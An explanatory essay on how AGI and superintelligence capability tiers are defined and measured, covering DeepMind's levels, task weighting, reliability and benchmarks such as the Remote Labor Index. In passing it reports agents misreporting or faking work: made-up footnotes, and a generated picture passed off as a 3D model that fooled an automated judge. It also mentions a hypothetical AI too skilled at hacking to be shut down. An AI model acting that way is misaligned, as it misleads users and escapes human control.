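# How to define capability tiers for AGI and superintelligence, and what they say about risk

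## What capability tiers are and what they are for

A capability tier groups AI systems by what they can do, whatever their design. The two best-known tiers are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which far exceeds people across virtually all tasks. A cognitive task is one that needs no physical skill, such as drafting a contract or planning an experiment. Narrow AI is below both tiers. An example is a chess program that beats every human player but can do nothing else. Researchers, companies and policymakers use these tiers to describe AI progress, predict it a few years ahead, and decide when a developer should take extra precautions.

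The short definitions leave open how capable a system must be to qualify. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" for one that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts on virtually everything people do. *AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, sets a higher bar for AGI. The system must automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of the online AI policy essay *Keep the Future Human*, sets a still higher bar for "full" AGI, which must perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of the top experts. No individual person can do this.

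METR would probably use "AGI" for a system that works at expert level, but never above it, on a broad range of cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues would place the same system above AGI, and they grant that it is arguably already a form of superintelligence. A company's prediction of AGI within three years is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the company uses.

### Where the terms came from

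The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), in which Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could destabilise relations between rival powers. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as managing a mine or planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could do this work in place of a human.

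The term spread by another route. In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and could not settle on a title. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that "Real AI" seemed too controversial and that Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only years later. Legg and Goertzel meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, and most later definitions have also focused on non-physical tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position: Levels of AGI* that Legg and Goertzel's definition does not specify which tasks or which people.

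OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires systems to outperform people rather than match them, adds a requirement for autonomy, and replaces cognitive tasks with economically valuable work. One advantage is that researchers can try to measure economic value. Morris and colleagues see two drawbacks: some abilities that people associate with intelligence have no clear market value, and economic figures would understate a system's ability if law or custom kept it from doing a job it could do. The principles that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in 2026 shift the emphasis from a future AGI towards the present, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

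The term "superintelligence" has a separate history. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, among them social skills, wisdom and creative work in science. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do far worse than one brain at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His later wording, quoted in AISafety.info's glossary of AI milestones, refers to any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

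In 1998, Bostrom measured AI against the best individual human brain. Genewein and colleagues measure it against large organisations instead, partly to avoid having to say where an individual AI ends and a collective of AI copies begins. Their standard is much higher. An AI that outclassed every living chemist, but not the chemical industry's combined research staff, could meet Bostrom's standard in chemistry and still fall short of theirs.

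Gubrud, Bostrom, and Morris and colleagues all define their terms by what a system can do, leaving aside how it works or whether it has experiences. This choice is practical because an evaluator can check whether a system finished a task, but there is no accepted way to find out whether a machine is conscious.

### Why divide the range at all

Ability comes in degrees. Goertzel concedes that "general" is a problematic word, because no real intelligence is totally general and some are more general than others. Genewein and colleagues make a similar point with the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of an agent's average performance across every task that a computer could in principle pose, with simpler tasks counting for more. Intelligence is a continuum on this scale, and the mathematics doesn't define a score at which AGI starts.

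Where to draw the lines between tiers is a choice, so the case for drawing them rests on their usefulness. Morris and colleagues compare their scale, which runs from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", with the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and regulators a shared vocabulary for self-driving cars. They want each level to have its own tests and list of risks. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that such labels are reductive but keeps them, arguing that they line up with points where AI's effects on society change.

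With a single threshold, by contrast, people can only argue about whether or not a system has reached AGI. At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disputed a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 already met OpenAI's definition of AGI, and she responded by setting out clearer milestones.

A drawback of tiers is that one label has to summarize an uneven set of abilities. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks because existing models already are, though they lack breadth. Someone who knows only that a system is "median human level" will therefore underestimate it in some areas, possibly including dangerous ones.

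### Four conditions

Together, the published definitions give four conditions that a system might meet. The ladder below is an illustration built from them, not an official scale.

1. The system does most cognitive tasks. This is AGI in Legg and Goertzel's sense. To apply it, someone has to fix the task coverage (the share of a stated set of tasks that the system can do at a stated standard) and the comparison group (the people whose performance sets that standard).
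2. The system does physical tasks as well, through robots or other machinery. Morris and colleagues count physical ability as extra generality and do not require it for AGI. METR mentions robots that could automate virtually all physical work as something AGI might lead to.
3. The system does beyond-human tasks, meaning tasks that no person or human organisation can do with stated time and tools. *Keep the Future Human* describes superintelligence in these terms, as capable of intellectual feats beyond any collection of humans.
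4. The system does better without people. A person who contributes to its work, or checks it, makes the result worse. Cotra calls this point "supremacy" when it arrives in a whole sector of the economy.

The conditions are roughly in order of difficulty for a system of broad ability, but not for narrow systems. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, outperforms the world's top scientists at that task and does nothing else. Chess programs already meet the fourth condition within chess, where a human partner no longer improves their play.

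Broad systems may also meet the conditions out of order. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI to reach supremacy in AI research before it can run the production of chips and power plants on its own. If she is right, AI will meet the fourth condition in one important field before it meets the second in another. Evaluators should therefore test each condition separately rather than assume that a system that meets a higher condition also meets the lower ones.

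### Tiers, capability thresholds and risk thresholds

People often confuse three things that serve different purposes. For example, suppose a country sorts road vehicles into classes by top speed, its law requires seat belts in any vehicle that can go faster than 40 km/h, and its transport ministry accepts at most five deaths per billion kilometres travelled.

The speed class corresponds to a capability tier, because it describes the vehicle without imposing any duty. The 40 km/h rule corresponds to a capability threshold, a measurable ability that is meant to trigger stated safety measures when it appears. The death rate corresponds to a risk threshold, the highest level of expected harm the country is willing to accept.

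Some invented figures show how they connect. Suppose that, according to crash records, people without seat belts die at a rate of two per billion kilometres in vehicles that can reach 30 km/h, five in vehicles that can reach 40 and twelve in vehicles that can reach 60. The ministry's limit is five, so it requires belts in vehicles that can go faster than 40 km/h. If belts don't bring the death rate in those vehicles down to the limit, the ministry needs another measure. If the public later tolerates only two deaths, the seat-belt speed drops to 30 km/h, but every vehicle stays in the same class.

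Some industries put such limits in writing. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

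For the most advanced AI systems, Koessler and colleagues recommend starting from the risk, as the imaginary ministry does. A company or regulator would first set a limit on acceptable risk. It would then model how an AI's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the ability where the expected harm would pass that limit.

AI has no equivalent of the crash records. Estimates of its risks are still highly unreliable, whereas abilities are easier to test, so the same authors advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in companies' safety frameworks. A capability threshold chosen without a risk threshold behind it is like a seat-belt speed chosen because it sounded sensible.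 It may be a good number, but nobody can say what death rate to expect from it.

Tiers and capability thresholds also differ in breadth. AGI and ASI describe ability across a huge range of tasks, while a capability threshold usually concerns one ability, such as giving real help to someone trying to build a biological weapon. A system can cross such a threshold while falling well short of AGI. AISafety.info describes a hypothetical AI that is neither an AGI nor a superintelligence but is so good at hacking that people could not practically shut it down. Precautions that depended on the "AGI" label would not cover that system.

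### How exact a tier has to be

Tiers serve forecasting, communication and the triggering of safety measures, and the precision that suits one of these uses can be wrong for another.

Tiers need the least detail when their purpose is communication. Genewein and colleagues want to discuss how AI might progress from AGI to ASI, which requires only a large gap between the two, so they deliberately draw no finer distinctions. A few broad categories also work well for readers new to the subject.

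Categories can still be too broad. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a three-level scale of narrow AI, AGI and ASI, and adds that most experts regard today's AI as narrow. That puts language models on the same level as a chess program. Yet Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of frontier models that include a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. The three-level scale has no tier for systems that are general but uneven, which are the ones most people now use. Adding one tier, such as Morris and colleagues' "Emerging AGI", would fix this.

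Forecasters need a more precise definition, one that would let a stranger say later whether, and in which year, the event happened. Cotra argues that for anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. The Decoder reports in *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* that Legg puts even odds on "minimal AGI" by that year, meaning an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expects "full AGI", which would include exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Two people who both predict "AGI" could therefore differ by half a decade without disagreeing about the technology.

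Tiers used as triggers need the most precise definitions, because money and safety depend on whether a tier has been reached and the parties may have reasons to dispute it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends making risk thresholds specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. This standard is sensible, and a tier that triggers safety measures should meet it too.

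OpenAI's charter shows what happens when a capability threshold is loosely defined. The company promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The probability and the period are clear enough, but "success" means building AGI, which the charter defines as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Two honest observers could read that phrase differently and disagree about whether the promise applied.

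A tier can have an exact definition and still be a poor guide to risk. Leaked documents reportedly showed that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as AI that generates $100 billion (in revenue according to *Keep the Future Human*, in profits according to METR). Accountants could check whether a system met this definition, but it depends on sales rather than abilities. It would exclude a dangerous system that its developer never sold and include any harmless product that sold well enough.

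## Setting how many tasks a system must do, and how well

A phrase like "most cognitive tasks" can be tested only after someone decides whom to compare the system with, which tasks to list, how to weight them, what share to require, how reliably the system must do them, and how much time it gets. Evaluators who differ on just one of these choices can reach opposite conclusions about the same system. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed levels that specify some of these choices and leave the rest open.

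### The DeepMind levels

Morris and colleagues rate a system on performance and generality. Performance is how well the system does a task compared with people, and it has six levels. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard, and it has only two values. A narrow system does one clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

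| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator Imagen | None |
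| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

A system's level is the standard it reaches on most tasks. A Competent AGI must at least match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and it may do far better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, and so rated them "Emerging AGI" overall. They think "Competent AGI" best matches most older definitions of AGI, including Legg's. They match the definition in OpenAI's charter to "Exceptional AGI", two levels higher.

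They derived the scale from six principles that they think any definition of AGI should follow:

1. Judge capabilities, not the processes behind them.
2. Require both generality and performance. A chatbot that will attempt anything but often gets it wrong isn't yet an AGI.
3. Test cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but don't require physical ones. Metacognitive tasks involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
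4. Judge potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job counts even if nobody has employed it.
5. Use tasks that people value in real life, even when they are harder to grade than standard test questions.
6. Define a path with several levels rather than a single endpoint.

Judging a system's potential can conflict with testing its real-life use. Morris and colleagues rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best pictures, so in practice it may have been only Competent. An evaluator has to decide whether a skilled operator or an ordinary user will run the test.

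### Whom to compare the system with

The percentiles in the DeepMind levels refer to adults who already have the relevant skill. For example, evaluators would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This is sensible because most people can't program, so a system that wrote very bad code would beat the median of all adults.

The bar is also much higher than it sounds, because the comparison group changes with every task. A Competent AGI has to match the median translator at translation, the median accountant at accounting and the median lawyer at drafting contracts. No person has ordinary professional skill in all of the hundreds of professions this level covers.

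*Keep the Future Human* sets a still higher bar for "full" AGI, at the level of top experts. It illustrates this bar with one person who combines the abilities of the ten most capable people the reader knows of, speaks 100 languages and never tires. The system must work without help or oversight, learn new skills and transfer them to new fields. In the essay's lower grades, "human-competitive" systems perform a broad range of tasks at an average human level, and the essay places OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in this group. "Expert-competitive" systems do most tasks at expert level but with limited autonomy. The only candidate the essay names is OpenAI's o3, and only for mathematics, programming and some hard sciences.

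A common objection to high bars is that they exclude almost all humans, who are the standard example of general intelligence. "Anything a person can do on a computer" includes whatever Einstein could have done on one, although it sounds like an ordinary level of ability. People can then say that AGI is far away because current models fail a test that nearly all humans would fail too. Critics of high bars would set AGI at the level of an average adult and use "superintelligence" for systems that match or exceed the best people.

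Defenders of the high bar reply that most of the interesting things humanity does are beyond most individuals. Decades of warnings about AGI were about systems that could do those things. If "AGI" comes to mean a system with average human ability, the public may think the warnings were about these less capable systems.

The two sides want the word for different purposes. An average-adult bar is better for describing what kind of system has arrived, and an expert bar is better for predicting what the system will do to science, the economy or security. A set of tiers can include both, as long as they have different names. A reasonable compromise is to compare the system with the median adult after a month's training in the task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but a general system ought to play at least as well as someone who has spent a month learning.

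The evaluator also has to decide what tools the people in the comparison group may use. Morris and colleagues leave this open, but they suggest that a fair test of a self-driving car would compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids. This reasoning is harder to apply to office work. If accountants in the comparison group may use AI, the standard rises whenever a better model comes out, but if AI is banned, they have to work in a way that few offices still do. The simplest solution is to choose a year and allow the tools that were in common use then.

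### Which tasks to list

Morris and colleagues deliberately don't provide a list of tasks. They say that their generality dimension doesn't settle which tasks count, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be required. Since nobody can list everything a general system might do, they want a "living" benchmark that testers keep adding tasks to.

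Evaluators who do write a list can base it on mental abilities or on paid work. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, chose abilities. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results. The list has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total:

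- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving them accurately
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Each ability divides into narrower ones, each with sample questions. Testers might ask a system what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, or to recall an address a user gave it earlier in the day.

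GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Scores varied widely between abilities. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 7 of the 10 points for reasoning, where GPT-4 got none. Neither model got any points for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every conversation.

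One problem with the method is that psychologists designed these tests for people. A person who can repeat a list of words after a delay can usually also remember what happened at work last week, but an AI might be able to do one without the other. Morris and colleagues had already warned that many human tests may not measure the same thing in a machine, and said researchers should check this before using them.

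Another dispute is over whether workarounds should count. Developers compensate for a model's poor long-term memory by giving it huge amounts of text to read before each task, and for unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these "capability contortions" and don't accept them as substitutes for the missing abilities. Someone who judges capabilities rather than processes could object that only the finished job matters. The best answer Hendrycks and colleagues have is that rereading everything is slow and expensive, and fails on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. If so, a test that included such work would reveal the weakness without anyone inspecting the system's memory.

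The paper also acknowledges the score's limits. The sample questions are in English and reflect particular cultures. A score of 100% would require mastering everything on the list, which many well-educated people haven't done. The score isn't meant to predict which jobs AI could automate.

A list based on paid work is better for that purpose. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include video animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the largest took over 100 hours and cost more than $10,000. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files needed for the work, and the professional's finished version.

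An AI system gets the brief and the files and produces its own version. Three human evaluators then compare it with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They agreed with each other 94% of the time. The "automation rate" is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

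They tried detailed marking schemes first and found that work could meet every listed requirement and still look unprofessional. The choice between a marking scheme and an overall judgement can also change which model ranks higher. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 meets the written requirements of AA-Briefcase, a knowledge-work test, more often than Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus ranks slightly higher when graders compare the two models' work directly.

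The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. It leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. It also leaves out physical work and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Mazeika and colleagues accept that an AI could score 100% and still be worse than people at the work they excluded.

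OpenAI's GDPval is another list of work tasks, covering a wide range of jobs in the US economy. Hundreds of experts helped build it, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Mazeika and colleagues say it covers kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. It therefore tests parts of jobs, unlike the Remote Labor Index, which tests whole commissions.

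### How to weight the tasks, and what share to require

Suppose an evaluator sorts 100 types of task into three groups. Group A contains short, routine tasks, group C contains a few long, well-paid ones, and group B falls in between. An AI can do everything in A, half of B and nothing in C.

| | Task types | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 50% | 35% |
| Group B | 15 | 30% | 35% |
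| Group C | 5 | 20% | 30% |
| What the AI can do (A and half of B) | 87.5 | 65% | 52.5% |

The AI covers 87.5% of tasks if the evaluator counts every type of task equally, 65% if the evaluator weights them by hours, and 52.5% if by wages. A developer could correctly announce that its system does nearly nine-tenths of all tasks, and a union could correctly reply that it does barely half of the work that people are paid for.

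The choice of how to weight tasks should depend on what the tier is for. Counting types of task measures breadth, which is closest to what "general" means. Weighting by hours measures how much working time the AI could take over. Weighting by wages measures the share of current payroll that the AI could affect, but it is a flawed measure of ability because once an AI does a task cheaply, the price of that task falls, and so does its weight. Wage-weighted coverage could then fall even as the AI improves. An evaluator can avoid this by using wages from a fixed year.

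Weights also affected the first results from the Remote Labor Index. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. GPT-5 completed only 1.7%, but its projects were worth $1,180, so it was behind Grok by number and ahead by value. These models completed only four or five projects each, so one expensive project was enough to change the order.

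Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their equal weights are one reasonable option among many. Doubling the weight of long-term memory storage to 20%, and shrinking the others to fit, would lower GPT-5's score from 57% to about 51%. Leaving memory storage out would raise the score to 63%.

After choosing the weights, the evaluator must set the share of tasks a system has to be able to do. If the share is 80%, the AI in the example passes by types of task but fails by hours and wages. If it is 60%, the AI also passes by hours but still fails by wages. If "most" just means more than half, it passes on all three. Morris and colleagues hesitate to give a number, but they expect the right share to be very high, though below 100%, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, a tester only has to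 find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read strictly, that would require 100%. They seem to mean that testers should keep looking until the only failures left are too obscure to matter, and two testers could easily disagree about when that is.

A single overall share can also hide total failure in one area behind strength in another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but zero for storing memories, which would severely limit it. They recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. A tier with a yes-or-no test could prevent the same problem by setting a minimum for each group. A rule that required 60% of all hours and at least a quarter of the hours in every group would fail the AI in the example, because it can do nothing in group C.

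### How reliably the system must do them

Two systems can both score 60% on a test of ten tasks if the first always completes the same six and fails the other four, while the second has a 60% chance of success at each of the ten. A company could hand six tasks to the first system and stop checking them, but it couldn't do that with any of the second system's tasks. If the evaluator counts only tasks that a system completes at least 95% of the time, the first system covers 60% of the tasks and the second covers none.

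A model that completes 40% of projects might be dependable at some kinds of work or unpredictable at all of them. A tester can't tell which from an automation rate based on one attempt per project, and has to run each task several times to find out.

Reliability matters more as work gets longer. Suppose a project has ten steps, the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The whole project would succeed about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To succeed 95% of the time, the AI would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

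This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nobody corrects them. If the system catches and repairs half of its mistakes, each step fails 2.5% of the time rather than 5%, and the project succeeds about 78% of the time. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, which helped to create the Remote Labor Index, describes a set-up that uses this effect. One AI agent does the work, another reviews it as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer is satisfied or the money runs out. This improved the results, because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work.

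The required reliability should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. When Epoch AI tested whether ChatGPT's agent could transfer an article to Epoch's newsletter, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent a version with garbled footnotes to more than ten thousand subscribers. An agent that pressed that button but did every other step perfectly would have scored well on a checklist and still left Epoch worse off than if it had not used the agent.

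### How much time to allow

The DeepMind levels vary the skill of the people a system is compared with, while "t-AGI", proposed by the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2023, varies how long those people get. A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* to do each one. A one-second AGI has to beat them at tasks like recognising objects in a picture. A one-hour AGI has to do better at sitting exams, diagnosing patients and writing short articles. At one day the tasks include negotiating business deals and developing new apps, and at one month they include supervising large projects and making scientific discoveries. A one-year AGI would beat experts at nearly everything, since people can usually split longer projects into parts. The idea also extends to groups of people, which matters more for superintelligence.

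t-AGI is appealing because it replaces one disputed threshold with a scale in familiar units of time. When Ngo proposed it, he thought existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

This approach works best if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR's "time horizons" rely on the same assumption, mostly for software. The Center for AI Safety looked for this pattern in the Remote Labor Index and found that AI models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer for people. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours. On a mixed list of tasks, a system could therefore be better than experts at some week-long tasks and worse at some ten-minute ones, so its *t* would depend heavily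 on which tasks the evaluator picked.

The evaluator must also decide how much time and money the AI gets. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and usually $50 of computing, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which is more expensive to run. The larger budget is close to the $200 that the median project cost when a person did it. Spending more doesn't always raise the score. On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting. At "Max" it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at a cheaper setting. A claim that a system has reached a tier should state the budget along with the score.

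Even when an AI has high task coverage and works very fast, the part of a job left to people can limit output. Suppose that a job takes ten hours and an AI does 90% of it a hundred times faster. The AI's part shrinks from nine hours to about five and a half minutes, but people still need an hour for the rest. The whole job takes about 65 minutes, so it is roughly nine times faster. Even if the AI did its part instantly, the job would be only ten times faster. The AI in the earlier example, which could do 65% of the hours, could speed up the total work by a factor of less than three.

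### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

The best system that Mazeika and colleagues tested in October 2025, an agent called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Over a third of the AI deliverables were incomplete, including eight-second videos when the client wanted eight minutes, and 18% had problems such as corrupted files. The Center for AI Safety reports that by mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8.

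That is a large rise for less than eight months, but better models may not account for all of it. Before testing Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety changed the software around the models, giving them over 30 professional applications and the reviewing agent. Scores also depend on who grades the work. An automated judge that the Center tried gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human evaluators had given it 6.3%. One reason was that checking the work requires the same software skills that the models lacked. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that came from an image generator instead of its own 3D model, and a judge would have had to open the 3D file to notice.

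The index compares the AI's work with that of the professional who did the original project. Another professional given the same brief would probably fail to match that work on some projects, so a typical freelancer would probably score below 100%, though we would have to test some to know how far below. A score of 15.8% therefore shouldn't be read as 15.8% of the way to human level.

Models do much better on GDPval. By early 2026, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably done better. Later models have continued to improve on a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026), where Fable 5 ranked first in June with a score of 1932. That score is a rating used to rank models, and it doesn't show how often they match an expert.

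The economic effects of models at that level remained muted, although the models should have been replacing experts if GDPval tasks were a fair sample of work. Epoch's explanation is that benchmarks favour clean, self-contained tasks that are easy to grade, while real jobs are full of messy ones. Its researcher Anson Ho tested this by giving AI agents three tasks from his own job. Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the website's predictions were wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many small errors that, even after about forty comments, Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT's agent copied the text of a finished article into the newsletter but made up the footnotes.

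Ho's trials tested ability directly, so they are better evidence of it than the muted economic effects. Companies can be slow to adopt a capable system for reasons of law, habit or cost, which is why Morris and colleagues judge a system's potential rather than its deployment. But Ho's trials were few, informal and limited to one person's job.

Epoch has since turned them into a regular evaluation, using tasks such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored an average of 65% on the marking scheme. The following month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results are compatible, since a research plan that earns two-thirds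 of the marks may still need so much repair that a manager would reject it.

Whether these systems are "Competent AGI" therefore depends mainly on the task list. The best models have probably reached that level on short, well-specified pieces of office work, as GDPval shows fairly well, but they haven't reached it on whole projects that a client or employer must accept. Fable 5 failed about 84% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and according to Franzen, only 49.1% of the newer Fable 5.2's patches on FrontierCode were good enough to merge into a real software project. Yet Fable 5.2 also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so its best work is far above the Competent level.

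A tier about automation is better based on whole projects, since they are what people pay for. Even with whole projects, models may soon meet a threshold of "most". If an evaluator defines "most" as more than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a model would need a little over three times Fable 5's score, which was about six times the best score from October 2025. A model that passed would still not have shown that it could tutor a student or manage a team, because the index doesn't include that work.

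## Deciding whether physical tasks count

The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work such as plumbing, nursing and cooking, as do most other tests of progress towards AGI. Anyone defining a capability tier has to decide whether to do the same. The choice currently makes a large difference because AI models do some computer work at expert level, while robots still struggle to load a dishwasher.

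### The case on each side

Like most definitions, the one by Morris and colleagues leaves out physical tasks. They note that robots seem to lag behind software. If a definition required physical tasks, slow progress in robotics could keep a system from counting as an AGI long after it had taken over most office work. A person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent, so it would be odd to make a machine's intelligence depend on having a working body.

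Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a system may need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. Even then, a tier's definition wouldn't have to mention bodies, because a system without this knowledge would fail the cognitive tests.

The main reason to include physical tasks is that they make up much of the work people are paid for. Suppose physical tasks take up 40% of an economy's working hours and cognitive tasks take up the rest. An AI that can do 80% of the cognitive work but nothing physical can do only 48% of all work, so whether it does "most" work depends on whether physical tasks count. Many jobs also mix the two kinds of task. A chemist plans an experiment at a desk and runs it at a bench, so an AI that takes over the planning still has to wait for someone to run the experiment.

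An AI that needs people for physical tasks depends on them to build and repair the machines it runs on, which limits what it could do against their wishes. A tier defined only by cognitive tasks doesn't measure this dependence.

An evaluator also can't infer physical ability from good results on written tests. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written scenarios and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written scenarios, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. One of the smaller models, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The situations were meant to provoke failures, so these rates aren't typical, but the gap between the two formats is still informative.

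The most practical solution is to keep "AGI" for cognitive tasks, as most people already do, and to make physical ability a separate condition with its own tests. Leaving the question open causes trouble. For example, OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work", which could include bricklaying. Morris and colleagues guessed that OpenAI didn't intend this, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. But Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, mentions an OpenAI employee who works on robotics, so the guess is less convincing now.

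### How the choice changes a tier

Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a "coffee test" for general intelligence, in which a machine must go into an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. The AI researcher Gary Marcus listed five tests for AGI, including a harder version of Wozniak's in which the machine must work as a competent cook in any kitchen. The other four are understanding a film, understanding a novel, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs into symbolic form.

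Only the kitchen test requires a body, so a system could pass the other four and still fail overall because nobody had built a good enough robot for it. Claude Fable 5.2, which formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, already does very well at the kind of work in the last test, but it would need a robot to attempt the cooking. Morris and colleagues add that a system that passed all five tests still might not be an AGI, because five tasks cover little of what people do.

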